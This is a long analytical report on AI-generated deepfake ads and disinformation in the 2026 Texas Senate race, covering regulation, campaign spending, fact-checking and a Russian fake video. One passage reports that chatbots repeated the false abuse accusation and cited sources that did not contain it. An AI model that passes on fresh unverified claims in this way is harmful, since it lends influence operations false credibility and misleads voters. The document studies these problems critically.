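Disclosure probably would not have changed much. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told Michigan Public (2026) that he was not sure AI-specific laws made much difference, and that political ads usually don't change voters' minds about candidates. But even if it changed no votes, a disclosure would have given viewers of the surgeon ad a way to learn that the man in the operating room was not Talarico.

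### Federal rules and the television stations

If Texas could not regulate Paxton's ads, federal law offered little alternative, because Congress had passed no general law on AI in campaign ads. Senators had introduced one bill to ban deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates and another to require disclosures. Both cleared a committee in May 2024, but neither became law.

In 2023, Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to declare that deceptive AI ads violate an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation". The commission declined to write a new rule in September 2024, saying instead that the ban applies to AI as it does to any other technology. The relevant part of that ban applies only to federal candidates and people working for them, and prohibits them from falsely claiming to speak or act on behalf of an opponent. It does not cover independent groups like Citizens for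 Sanity. "King James" put words in Talarico's mouth, but it ended with Paxton on screen approving the message, so Paxton could say that he had never pretended the ad was Talarico's.

The commission needs four votes to act. It lost its quorum at the start of May 2025, so it could not rule on complaints for at least the rest of that year.

The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, proposed in July 2024 that stations announce when a political ad contains AI-generated material. Brendan Carr, who opposed the idea, became chairman in January 2025, and the proposal appears to have gone no further.

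The federal Communications Act bars broadcasters from censoring an ad by a legally qualified candidate if the candidate's own voice or picture appears in it. It also requires stations to give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime. Because stations cannot censor such ads, the Supreme Court held in 1959 that they cannot be sued for defamation over what a candidate says in them.

Paxton's appearance at the end of "King James" therefore satisfied the rule on approval statements and also put the ad in the protected category. If his campaign had bought time for it, a Texas station could not have rejected it because the Talarico in it was fake, or insisted on adding an AI disclaimer, even if Talarico's lawyers had objected.

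The rule is more defensible than this case suggests. Station owners have political interests, and few people would want them to decide which of a candidate's claims the public may hear. Congress chose to make candidates answer for their own ads long before AI could convincingly imitate their opponents.

None of this protected the dress ad, because stations can turn down ads from outside groups. They can also be liable for defamation if they air one, although a public figure like Talarico would have to prove that the station knew the ad was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Campaigns often use that risk to pressure stations into dropping an outside group's ad. A station manager could have refused the dress ad because it lacked an AI disclaimer, or simply because they found it distasteful.

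There is no report that any station refused the ad, or that Talarico's campaign asked one to. This is weak evidence of stations' views, since few may have been offered the ad. The no-censorship rule does not apply to websites and social media companies, so they were free to reject both "King James" and the dress ad, but X carried both.

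## Talarico's reply ads and the parties' different use of AI

James Talarico had no quick legal way to stop the deepfakes, and through the summer his campaign mostly answered them with short statements to reporters. In the fall he replied with an ad in which he walks among television sets playing the attack ads and denies specific claims in them. He then says he doesn't have to use AI "because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Raw America (2026), a Substack account of the progressive site Raw Story, shared the clip on October 2, a little over three weeks after "King James" came out.

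### The case against Paxton

The line works only if voters already have some idea of the truth about Paxton. Talarico had started telling them on August 29, in his first negative television ad of the race. The Texas Tribune reported that the 30-second spot, "Most Corrupt", would first air during Texas Christian University's opening football game, as part of an existing statewide ad buy of at least $10 million. Before that week he had spent nearly $29 million on ads, almost all of them positive, featuring his years as a teacher, his grandfather and the cost of living.

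In "Most Corrupt", Talarico calls Paxton "the most corrupt politician in Texas" and points to his 2023 impeachment and his large real estate portfolio. The label is an opinion, supported in part by the fact of the impeachment. Owning a lot of real estate is weaker evidence of corruption because it is not wrongdoing. The ad could have made a more specific charge, since the Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Paxtons had signed mortgage documents naming three different houses as their primary residence.

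Paxton's adviser Nick Maddux called all this "debunked insider attacks". The accusers were insiders, Paxton's own senior deputies, but nobody had debunked their accusations. The state Senate acquitted him on every charge, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. But when four of the deputies sued over their firing, Paxton's office chose not to contest the facts, and in 2025 a Texas judge awarded them $6.6 million. Talarico could fairly say that senior officials had made serious accusations against Paxton, but no criminal court had convicted him, so voters still had to judge for themselves whether he was "corrupt".

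### Whether to replay an attack

Talarico replayed the attacks in his reply ads, although his campaign had mostly left the dress ad unanswered rather than spread it further. Replying also takes time and money. Zelly Martin, the communication professor who criticized the Texas deepfake law, told PolitiFact that candidates would have to spend more time on false narratives when they should be getting their own message out.

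Keeping quiet made sense in June because the dress ad had a modest budget and Talarico's side dominated broadcast advertising. Fortune (2026) reported on September 8 that he and allied groups had spent nearly $30 million on advertising since the May runoff, compared with less than $3 million by groups supporting Paxton.

That advantage disappeared after Labor Day. Advertisers spent more than $112 million on the race from September 8 to 27, and 82.5 percent of it came from outside groups, according to *2026 Elections* (2026) by the Wesleyan Media Project, a team of political scientists who track election advertising. The project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) shows that only 27 percent of the $96 million spent in Texas over the next two weeks favored Talarico.

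Republicans spent much of their money on ads with the same themes as the deepfakes, including tens of millions of dollars on transgender issues in September alone. By October, Texans who watched television had probably already heard the accusations, so Talarico risked less by repeating them. But Paxton seems to have spent little to promote the deepfake "King James", so some viewers may have first seen part of it in Talarico's reply.

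Research on corrections suggests this was a reasonable risk. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Stephan Lewandowsky, John Cook and colleagues, advises leaving a false claim alone while few people have heard it and answering it once it has spread. It also found little support for researchers' earlier fear that repeating a falsehood to correct it makes people believe it more.

The staging also helped. The deepfakes play on television sets in the shot, so viewers can see that they are somebody else's ads and can compare the synthetic Talarico with the real one walking past. A written denial or a narrator could not have offered that comparison.

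### AI as a sign of dishonesty

Talarico denied the claims and, with the line about the truth, implied that Paxton's side faked videos because it had nothing real to use. Voters who accepted that would see each new deepfake as more evidence that Paxton was dishonest, already the main charge against him. Talarico's spokesman had made the same argument in September, when he said Paxton's side couldn't rely on facts, but an ad reaches far more people than a newspaper quotation.

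Talarico's argument is clever but a little too convenient, because a campaign can make a fake video about something true. A viewer who assumed every line in the deepfakes was invented would be wrong, since the line "a Christian who hates Christianity" was not made up. Paxton was also not responsible for the outside groups' ads. But Talarico was right on the main point, because Paxton's campaign could have criticized his views without faking a speech.

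The line also made it harder for Talarico to use AI himself. If he released an ad with an AI-generated Paxton, even an obvious cartoon, Republicans could easily respond that he had said he didn't need AI.

Later in the fall, his campaign made the contrast explicit by labeling an ad "Made by humans, not AI". The ad was about data centers, the buildings of computers that run AI and other online services. The label was a boast, unlike an AI disclaimer, which warns viewers about what they are watching. No law required the label, and viewers had no way to check it.

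Data centers suited such a label because many voters disliked them. MPR News (2026) carried an NPR report that the number of ads mentioning data centers had risen from a handful in January to about 164 in August. Democrats had run 127 ads and Republicans 67. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 percent of Americans worried that data centers would raise electricity costs. Half of Republicans and two-thirds of Democrats said they would oppose one in their community. Talarico needed votes from some of those Republicans, and he could appeal to them on data centers without discussing religion or gender.

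Campaign totals give only a rough idea of what the two reply ads could have cost. Talarico's campaign spent $16.6 million on advertising from September 28 to October 11, and Paxton's spent about $670,000. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, noted that outside groups pay more per ad, so Talarico's money bought more ads than the same amount from a super PAC would have. Over the next two weeks, the Democratic share of Texas ad spending rose to 33 percent of the $89 million total, according to the project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

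### How researchers counted the AI ads

Republicans also accounted for most of the spending on AI ads nationally. In October, the Wesleyan project estimated that advertisers had spent more than $137 million on ads made or enhanced with AI during the 2026 election cycle, with 88 percent coming from Republican sponsors. The project had identified less than $50,000 in such spending for the whole 2024 cycle.

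For *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project researchers collected ads that news outlets or the tracking firm AdImpact had described as using AI, and searched for ads with an AI disclaimer. Their coders, who watch and classify political ads, also flagged pictures that looked AI-made, which the team then confirmed. For each ad, the researchers used AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent to show it on broadcast television, streaming services and websites.

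| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican or conservative share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The total kept rising until the election. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cited a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter and wrote that Republican-affiliated groups released 90 percent of the ads. The 90 percent is more likely a share of the spending, because to get from 81 to 90 percent of all ads in less than a month, Republicans would have needed to release about 200 new ones while nobody else released any.

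These figures measure what sponsors paid to show the ads, which may have cost very little to make. An ad with a single AI-made shot counts in full, so the $137 million did not all go to deepfakes. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reported for NPR that candidates were also using AI to improve their own image. Even the final figure of $187 million was less than 3 percent of total ad spending for the cycle, which had passed $7 billion by late October.

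The researchers call their count an underestimate, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and skillful uses of AI are hard to spot. The growth since May comes partly from better searching, since the coders had only just begun looking for AI then. Better searching could also explain some of the drop in the share of ads with disclaimers, because once coders started judging the pictures, they could add ads that a search for disclaimers would miss. The comparison with 2024 has a similar problem, because the project described its AI count as a new line of analysis in May 2026. But no plausible gap in the 2024 search would account for an increase from $50,000 to $137 million.

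The method may also exaggerate the difference between the parties. Michael Franz, another co-director, said in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) that the team catches "the obvious deepfakes" and misses less obvious uses. If Republicans mostly used AI to fake their opponents and Democrats mostly used it to fill in backgrounds, the researchers would find a larger share of the Republican ads. Still, undetected Democratic ads seem unlikely to close a gap this wide, especially since reporters were looking for AI in both parties' ads.

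### Why Republicans used it

AI appealed to ad-makers partly because it could show an opponent with unpopular politicians. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that AI had let Republicans show their opponents alongside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Ad-makers previously needed a real photograph of the two together, or had to put separate pictures side by side. Franz gave an example from the race for governor of Maine, where an ad attacking a Republican shows him holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back.

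AI also speeds up ad production. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, points to the tight deadlines that election calendars impose on campaigns and ad-makers. When an opponent says something damaging on a podcast, a campaign can use AI to produce a scene about it within a day or so.

In defending its Schumer and Talarico videos, the National Republican Senatorial Committee also argued that AI could show voters words that existed only in print. It said campaigns that refused to adapt would lose, but offered no evidence for this.

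Republicans' campaign funding probably mattered too. Ridout said they were relying on outside groups more than Democrats were in 2026, and such groups have no candidate of their own to embarrass. But Democrats also have large super PACs, so this can only be part of the explanation. Republican consultants may also have been more comfortable with the tools. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants that Greenwood cites, more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day.

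### Why Democrats mostly kept it off the screen

Democrats had more to lose from being caught using fake videos. The Wesleyan Media Project found that ads in federal races mentioned government ethics more often in 2026 than in any election cycle since at least 2012, and that Democratic ads were much more likely than Republican ones to raise it. A party that accuses its opponents of corruption weakens its case if it also fabricates video of them. Democrats were also running more ads about data centers, and using AI to make those would have been awkward. A survey released in October found overwhelming disapproval of fake videos of opponents, so Democrats could also expect voters to object.

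Some of this caution was deliberate policy. In 2025, Wired reported that a National Democratic Training Committee course discouraged candidates and campaign staff from making deepfakes of opponents or using AI to impersonate real people. The course also taught them to use AI to write messages to voters, produce social media posts and research their districts and opponents.

Democrats also ran AI ads. By early September, Democratic sponsors accounted for 14 percent of the AI ad spending the Wesleyan project had found, or about $11 million. That is more than 200 times what the project found from all sponsors in the 2024 cycle.

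The parties differed less in their use of AI off screen. In the consultants' survey, 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier, and nearly half used it several times a day. Greenwood lists drafting scripts, analyzing data and writing fundraising emails among the common tasks. The New York Times reported as early as March 2023 that the Democratic Party was testing AI for first drafts of fundraising emails, and that these emails often did better than ones written entirely by people.

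A campaign can use a chatbot to draft an email and condemn deepfakes without hypocrisy, because the email does not show anyone saying something they never said. Talarico's line about the truth is consistent with doing both, since it concerned attacks on Paxton. The label on his data center ad, "Made by humans, not AI," was a broader promise. It would not have been quite true if anyone on his team had used AI to draft the script or clean up the sound.

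## Disputed and fake recordings in October that were not ads

Two recordings that spread on X in October were not campaign ads, unlike the deepfakes that Talarico replayed in his own ads. One was a phone call, posted as proof that Talarico had been a patient at a psychiatric hospital in Ohio. The other was a video in which a man posing as a former student accused Talarico of sexual assault.

Neither claim was substantiated, and nobody has shown that Paxton's campaign or any other was involved in either. The video is very probably AI-generated, but nobody has established that any part of the phone call is.

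### The call to an Ohio hospital

Talarico was out of public view from September 30 to October 9, about a month before the election. His campaign said he had the flu, but conservative commentators offered other explanations.

On Sunday, October 11, the conservative influencer Nick Sortor posted a 47-second recording and wrote that it exposed the flu story as a lie. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) includes a transcript, in which a man asks, "Ok, so nothing for James Talarico?" A woman, who confirms that the man has reached the Lindner Center of Hope in Mason, Ohio, checks and says it looks like Talarico "was just discharged this evening".

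The man's "so nothing" suggests that the woman had already searched for the name without finding it, and the full call confirms this. Current Revolt, a Texas outlet, obtained the whole recording, which lasted nearly seven minutes, and Sortor's clip came from the end. Raw Story's *MAGA operative's Talarico denial explodes in his face* (2026), which draws on Current Revolt and Rolling Stone, quotes the woman saying that she could find nobody of that name discharged in the last four days and that he wasn't in the building, but she gave the opposite answer ten seconds later.

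Sortor told Current Revolt that he had not placed the call. The caller was Rhein Amacher, who says he worked on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. Amacher admitted posing as a cousin named "Tim" and giving the hospital a made-up patient code.

The recording also conflicts with Talarico's schedule. Amacher said that "this evening" meant Saturday, October 10. Talarico met voters at the Austin City Limits music festival on October 9 and attended a concert in Dallas on October 10. For the recording to be accurate, he would have had to leave a hospital near Cincinnati and attend the Dallas concert on the same evening. Sortor's post contradicted the woman's account by placing the discharge "earlier this week".

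The hospital announced on Sunday evening that Talarico "has never received treatment" there. He shared the statement and added, "I've never even been to Ohio", with a laughing emoji. His campaign called the claim a lie meant to support "a pathetic conspiracy theory". His public appearances that weekend were also evidence against the claim, and they did not depend on the word of Talarico, who had an obvious interest in denying it, or of the hospital, which might be embarrassed if an employee had discussed a patient with a stranger.

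Conservative sites treated the recording differently. On the day Sortor posted it, PJ Media published *Bombshell Audio CONFIRMS Talarico's Stay at Mental Health Facility* (Margolis, 2026), which presented the recording as proof. About five hours later, going by the time stamps, Townhall, which has the same owner, published *The Full Audio of the Talarico-Ohio Mental Health Center Call* (Vespa, 2026), which pointed to the conflicting timelines. PolitiFact's Ellen Hine soon rated the claim Pants on Fire, the site's lowest rating, according to *PolitiFact Debunks Talarico Mental Hospital Claim, Rates Paxton Puppy Ad Mostly False* (2026). *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't* (Saul, 2026) mentions that The New York Times also had footage of Talarico at home with the flu.

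#### Whether AI made the voice

Many people suspected that the recording was AI-generated. Saul, who founded the political newsletter Tangle, raised the question in a headline, *Was the Talarico Audio AI?* (2026). No published analysis appears to have established whether it was. The woman could have been a hospital employee who made a mistake, a person playing a part, or a synthetic voice.

If she was an employee, she disclosed a patient's discharge to a caller who gave a false name and a false code. Raw Story's *'Whoa': MAGA influencer's secret Talarico call sparks outrage and HIPAA warnings* (2026) raised the privacy problem under HIPAA, the federal law that limits what hospitals may disclose about patients. That makes her answer surprising, but she may have misread a screen or wanted to end a long call with a persistent caller who claimed to be a cousin.

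A mistake explains the recording at least as well as AI does. Someone who faked the call would have had little reason to produce several more minutes in which the woman contradicts the story. The clip misled people mainly because it left out her earlier answer, and that cut didn't require AI. In May, Paxton's campaign had made similar cuts to real clips of Talarico without it.

### The man posing as a former student

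On October 20, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account in the name of one of Talarico's real former students posted two videos of a man making the accusation to the camera. The account holder had some of the background right, since Talarico taught English and language arts at a San Antonio middle school from 2011 to 2013 and the student had been in his class.

Fact-checker Ed Payne reached the real man by phone the next day for Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). "I've looked at it, and it's not me," the man said, and called the video "very bad AI". He said Talarico had never abused him and had been "a great teacher". He guessed somebody had taken pictures from his Facebook account.

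This was the decisive check, because the accusation had only one source and the person it named rejected all of it. Payne also ran both videos through Hive's detection tool, which scored them 99.1 and 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated. Such scores can be wrong, especially for video that a website has compressed, so they are supporting evidence rather than proof. He noticed lips that didn't quite match the sound, unnatural blinking, a monotone voice, and a body and background that hardly moved. He also searched for news reports of the accusation and found none from established outlets.

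PolitiFact rated this claim Pants on Fire too, as Ravitch (2026) noted in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake*.

#### Who made it

Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, concluded on October 21 that the videos were "very likely" deepfakes. It had high confidence that they came from Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation. Researchers at Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also attributed them to Storm-1516, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

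The operation had used almost the same story in October 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. Early reports called the Walz video AI-generated, but later analysis found that it was an impersonation made without AI, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. That history is a good reason for Graphika's "very likely".

Private and academic researchers attributed the fakes to Russia. Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, a commentary newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, found no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or the federal cybersecurity agency by the night before the election. Two senior Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, said after a classified briefing on October 21 that Russia was "going after Democrats".

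#### How it spread

Somebody created the account in September and waited a month before using it. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) describes how fifteen bots shared the accusation at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers shared it too. The threat intelligence company Alethea counted more than 850,000 views in the first 24 hours. X suspended the account, but the total eventually passed 1.3 million. Some of those views came from people outside Texas and people who didn't believe the accusation, and some may have come from bots.

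Almost 24 hours later, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false story, and so did the AI Overview that Google shows above its search results, citing pages that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that when a claim is new, no reliable article about it may exist yet, so a chatbot that searches for an answer finds mostly the claim itself. Researchers call this lack of reliable information a data void.

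Brandt is not sure that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots, and it may just have benefited from them. Either way, a voter who tried to check a rumor with a chatbot could have received what looked like confirmation.

Asking a chatbot to examine the video might not have helped much. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had created themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

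People can't reliably detect deepfakes either. In a Utah Valley University study described in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, no demographic or political group could dependably identify them, and the most confident participants were three times as likely to be wrong. The real student spotted the fake immediately, but he knew he had never recorded it.

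No published poll appears to have asked Texans whether they believed either October story, so nobody can say how well they told real from fake.

### Who could be held responsible

Only the student video is fully anonymous, though people often describe both items that way. Sortor posted the phone call under his own name, and reporters identified Amacher within a day. In the call, only the woman on the line remains unidentified.

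| Item | Who released it | AI disclaimer | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March video of Talarico's posts | The NRSC | Yes, small and faint | The NRSC, which defended it publicly |
| "King James" | Paxton's campaign | Unclear | Paxton, who approves it on screen |
| Ohio phone call | Nick Sortor | None, and no proof of AI | Sortor and Amacher, in part |
| Former-student video | An account using a stolen identity | None | Nobody |

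The sponsored ads also misled people, but voters could hold their sponsors responsible. Reporters could question the NRSC, and a voter who disliked "King James" could vote against Paxton. Fact-checkers such as Gore could compare that ad with Talarico's real remarks. The student video had no original to compare it with, so fact-checkers had to find the man whose name the account had taken.

A disclaimer rule would not have helped with either October recording. Storm-1516 would almost certainly not have labeled its own fake video, and the phone call, if real, needed no AI label. Both appeared within the Texas deepfake law's 30-day window, but the law doesn't cover audio like the phone call, and Texas prosecutors would have had little chance of reaching the video's makers in Russia.

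### The liar's dividend

Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a person caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake and hope to be believed. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor who studies elections and technology, has warned that voters may stop believing real evidence, and that this may do more harm than the fakes that fool them.

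The dividend can be small. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal, and some then read a statement from the politician calling the story false. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but it did little when they had watched it on video. The researchers collected these answers before convincing AI video was common, so the result is only partly reassuring.

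Talarico's spokesman could have blamed AI in June, when a 2021 podcast in which Talarico called himself "a Christian who hates Christianity" resurfaced after months of deepfakes of him. The spokesman instead argued about what the words meant. In October, neither Talarico's post nor the campaign statement that Lead Stories quotes called the hospital recording AI-generated. Both gave facts that other people could check, which is a better answer than calling it a deepfake because it works whether or not the recording is real.

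The dispute over Amacher's remarks is a small example of what voters would lose if they stopped trusting recordings. Current Revolt reported that Amacher had said news outlets turned down the hospital story over legal concerns. He adamantly denied it, and the outlet responded with a recording of his remarks, according to Raw Story. If people assumed that any inconvenient audio was AI, they might have believed his denial, and the footage of Talarico sick at home would have been less convincing too.

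Most of the documented harm in October came from false stories that reached a large audience before the corrections did. This doesn't refute Persily, because when viewers dismiss a true recording, they leave no view count and give fact-checkers nothing to correct. The student video may do this kind of damage later. Storm-1516 has now attributed a false accusation of abuse to a politician's former student in two consecutive elections, so a real former student who comes forward about another candidate may first have to prove that he exists.

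## How the press covered the ads

News outlets disagreed most about "King James", Paxton's September ad, because it mixes real quotations from Talarico with fabricated ones. Conservative outlets mostly focused on the real quotations, while The Advocate and the San Antonio Current focused on the fabricated ones. Other outlets wrote about AI in campaigns generally.

### "King James" in the headlines

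Giatti's article in The Christian Post, an evangelical news site, had the headline "Paxton Points to Talarico's Own Claims about God, Jesus", followed by the quotation "God is not a Christian". Neither the headline nor the summary mentions AI, so anyone who saw only those would assume that Paxton had found a recording. The quotation in the headline is closer to the wording of Talarico's sermon than the ad is. WND joined in the ad's joke with a headline about a "King James Talarico Bible".

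Blaze Media told readers at once that the ad was AI-generated, but described it as a set of "real Talarico quotes" and gave them little help in judging the quotes. In June, it had covered the podcast in which Talarico called himself a Christian who hates Christianity, and it printed his next words, about always being drawn back to the faith. In September, it quoted the line again as part of Paxton's script, without that explanation beside it.

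The Advocate called the ad "literally fake" in its headline. The article is fairer and acknowledges that the script contains fragments of real remarks, giving the background to three of them. But it doesn't mention the lines saying that God is not a Christian and that Jesus never asked for worship. Both have a source in Talarico's preaching and would probably trouble churchgoers most. The headline also calls the ad an "anti-trans attack", although most of the script is about Christianity.

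The San Antonio Current described "phony footage" and "fake passages from the Bible" but did not mention that any of the lines came from Talarico. It quoted his spokesman's accusation that Paxton "can't rely on facts" without a counterpoint. To show how convincing deepfakes are, it cited a survey in which fewer than 0.1 percent of people reliably identified them. The survey came from iProov, which sells identity verification, and was not about these ads.

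Blaze Media's coverage would lead readers to expect a recording of every line in "King James", while the Current's would lead them to expect none.

Other reporters treated the ad as one example of a trend. Asch's story for the public radio program Texas Standard had the headline "Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad. He's not the only one". This framing helps listeners understand how campaigns are changing, but not whether Talarico believes what the ad has him say.

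Axios had taken a similar approach in June, starting with the dress ad and then covering ads in other states, including one from a Kentucky primary that showed a fake Representative Thomas Massie holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen. Under a heading that said Republicans were not alone, it listed AI ads by Jasmine Crockett, Andrew Cuomo and Maryland Democrat Harry Dunn. None of these ads showed a lifelike opponent giving a speech. Cuomo's showed Cuomo himself working as a subway conductor and a window washer. The list was accurate, but it made the two parties' practices look more alike than they were.

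Shamy opened an article in The Texas Observer with the dress ad, Cornyn's dance with Crockett and the "Love Shack" parody, and wrote that AI had taken attacks to "new heights of absurdity and debasement". Shamy didn't say in the opening who made the dress ad, which matters because the other two came from candidates who were accountable for them.

Shamy was better on the business behind the ads. The Republican firm FP1 Strategies said its creative director took one day to make Cornyn's ad showing Wesley Hunt with a Pomeranian. The ad then won four Reed Awards from the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, while other parts of the press were worrying about AI ads.

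The Washington Post covered the ads as a contest between party strategies. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) began with Talarico's reply ad, in which he denies being a member of the Chinese Communist Party and supporting "sex change surgeries for kids". Shuham interviewed Democratic strategists about why they avoided such ads, but did not mention that some of the lines about religion were real. A reader could easily conclude that those lines were as baseless as the one about the Communist Party.

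Each of the omitted details would have fit in the available space. Axios explained in one sentence of its September article that the ad "was based on real remarks" but altered some of the wording.

### Why a true-or-false rating does not fit

PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale from True to Pants on Fire, which works best for one statement by one speaker. An ad with a synthetic Talarico makes at least two claims, that he said the words and that he performed the scene. For the National Republican Senatorial Committee's March video, it was mostly true that he said the words but false that he performed the scene.

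A rating of True would therefore have endorsed a fake, while False would have suggested that Talarico never wrote the posts. Half True might have led readers to think that about half the posts were genuine. "King James" is even harder to rate because the answer to the first question changes from line to line.

PolitiFact covered two ads that used the shortened "welcome mat" quotation. Paxton's May ad used a real clip, and Tuquero (2026) rated that version Mostly False in *Did James Talarico say US border should have ‘a giant welcome mat’?* In June, Tuquero covered the AI version, a border ad from Citizens for Sanity, in a longer article about the whole series and gave no rating.

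This is understandable, since Paxton's ad had attributed a particular sentence to Talarico and the June ad mostly used pictures. Unfortunately, it meant that the more heavily fabricated ad did not receive a short verdict that an opponent could quote in a reply.

Tuquero sorted the ads by how they misled instead of rating them. Some, such as the border ad, used real remarks without their context. Others exaggerated Talarico's positions, and she put the dress ad in this group. She called the song's line about changing the gender of "all your offspring" inaccurate, citing his June 8 statement against surgery for minors. She was right, but she left out his 2023 vote against the ban on transition treatment.

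PolitiFact could have rated the claim about Talarico's position separately, as it did with Texas PAC's ad about taxpayer-funded surgery. Such a rating doesn't depend on whether the video is real, so it would work for an AI ad too, as long as the fact-checker also explains that the scene is fake.

FactCheck.org doesn't rate ads on a scale, so the lack of a rating for "King James" doesn't indicate how hard the ad was to judge. Gore focused on missing context. *Paxton Ad Takes Talarico Taxes Comments Out of Context* (Robertson, 2026) took much the same approach to a later ad. Talarico had said that wealthy people were welcome in his movement if they accepted higher taxes and less political influence. The ad left out his reference to the wealthy and presented him as wanting to raise all kinds of taxes.

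Reporters can effectively rebut a shortened quotation by restoring the missing words, but this doesn't work for a line like "Let there be six genders", which has no original.

In May, the Dallas Observer went through the six real clips in Paxton's first general-election ad one at a time, explaining each and judging whether the ad used it honestly. It judged "I love the trans children" to be the clip taken most badly out of context. The same method would have suited "King James", because a fact-checker could confirm the podcast line and reject the one about six genders instead of giving both a single verdict.

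| What was checked | Checked by | AI-generated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March video of Talarico's posts | Dale, CNN | Yes | Explanation |
| Paxton's "welcome mat" clip | Tuquero, PolitiFact | No | Rated Mostly False |
| Paxton's six clips in May | Dallas Observer | No | A verdict on each clip |
| Citizens for Sanity series | Tuquero, PolitiFact | Yes | Explanation |
| "A Christian who hates Christianity" | Media Bias Fact Check | No | Listed as True |
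| "King James" | Gore, FactCheck.org | Yes | Explanation |

The True rating for the podcast line appeared in late June, more than two months before the "King James" ad. A voter who looked up the line after seeing the ad would have found it correctly rated True, and might have assumed that the rest of the speech was genuine too.

Fact-checkers can still rate some AI videos. PolitiFact rated the October video of a supposed former student Pants on Fire because both the words and the performance were fake.

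### "Jail time" and other opinions

Three days after the American Principles Project posted its surgeon ad, Raw Story reported in a headline that "'Jail time' calls surge". The article first quoted Amanda Moore, a journalist in Washington, who wrote on X that using an AI version of a candidate in a political ad "should result in jail time". The next person quoted, the Democratic strategist Max Flugrath, called the ad "absolutely insane" but did not call for jail time. Others may have agreed with Moore, but the article is poor evidence of a surge.

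Her proposal was also much broader than the Texas deepfake law. Taken literally, it would cover an obvious parody with a large AI disclaimer, at any time of year. A technology journalist quoted by Common Dreams after the dress ad said only that "undisclosed" AI political advertising should be "illegal yesterday", a rule that a sponsor could satisfy by adding a disclaimer.

Texas commentators disagreed too. Pat Gray, whose employer is based near Dallas, expected Democrats to "scream" about the AI in "King James" and thought they had no grounds to, according to Blaze Media. The San Antonio Current included its opinion in a news story, writing that uses of AI like Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick's football ad "score cheap political points and trick voters". It questioned whether Patrick was serious about regulating deepfakes, since he had asked the legislature in 2024 to act on those that simulate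 child pornography. That comparison is weak, because someone can want to outlaw sexual images of children and still think that mocking an opponent should be legal.

### How coverage carried the ads further

Egan and Stein wrote that Republican culture-war attacks were "as dog-bites-man as it gets in politics", meaning too ordinary to be news. The dress ad stood out for its content. Citizens for Sanity could have bought a conventional ad about Talarico and transgender children for the same money, but few national reporters would have written about it.

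Sponsors also gave conservative outlets an early look at the ads. The Washington Examiner labeled its March story on the NRSC video "EXCLUSIVE" and wrote that it had seen the ad first. In the headline, the Examiner included the committee's argument that these were Talarico's words and also called the ad a deepfake. The article also repeated the NRSC's unsupported claim about open borders.

In June, Citizens for Sanity announced its ad buy exclusively through the Daily Caller, according to The Advocate. An exclusive gives a reporter a reason to publish quickly, often with little besides the sponsor's account, and gives other outlets a story to cite. Griffing published the clip and the full lyrics the same day. Common Dreams, which strongly opposed the ad, took the size of the buy from the Daily Caller's report.

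The Daily BS, a conservative site, openly admired the ad in *AI Talarico belts out trans anthem in dress*. It printed the lyrics and wrote that if the goal was attention, "mission accomplished". It added that Talarico's opponents could "simply replay" his "own past comments", though the song contains none of them.

Griffing and The Daily BS both repeated the six-figure claim without citing an order for airtime. Television stations must post records of political ad orders in public files on a Federal Communications Commission website, so reporters could have looked for one. If reporters don't check, a group can leak a large number, spend less, and still get the publicity.

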